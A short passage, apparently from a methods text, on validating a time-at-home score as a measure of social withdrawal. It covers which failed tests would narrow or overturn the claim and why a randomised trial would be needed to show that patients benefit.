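Some failures would only narrow the claim. For example, if time at home tracked withdrawal in everyone except carers, the team could exclude carers from the context of use and test the narrower claim at the second clinic. Failure in the comparison with illness would be more serious, because the team would have to drop the name "social withdrawal". If the claim passed every test, a therapist could treat a rise in the score as a sign of withdrawal. Calling it a depression score would require another set of studies, and only a randomised trial could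 show whether patients benefit when their therapist sees the score.
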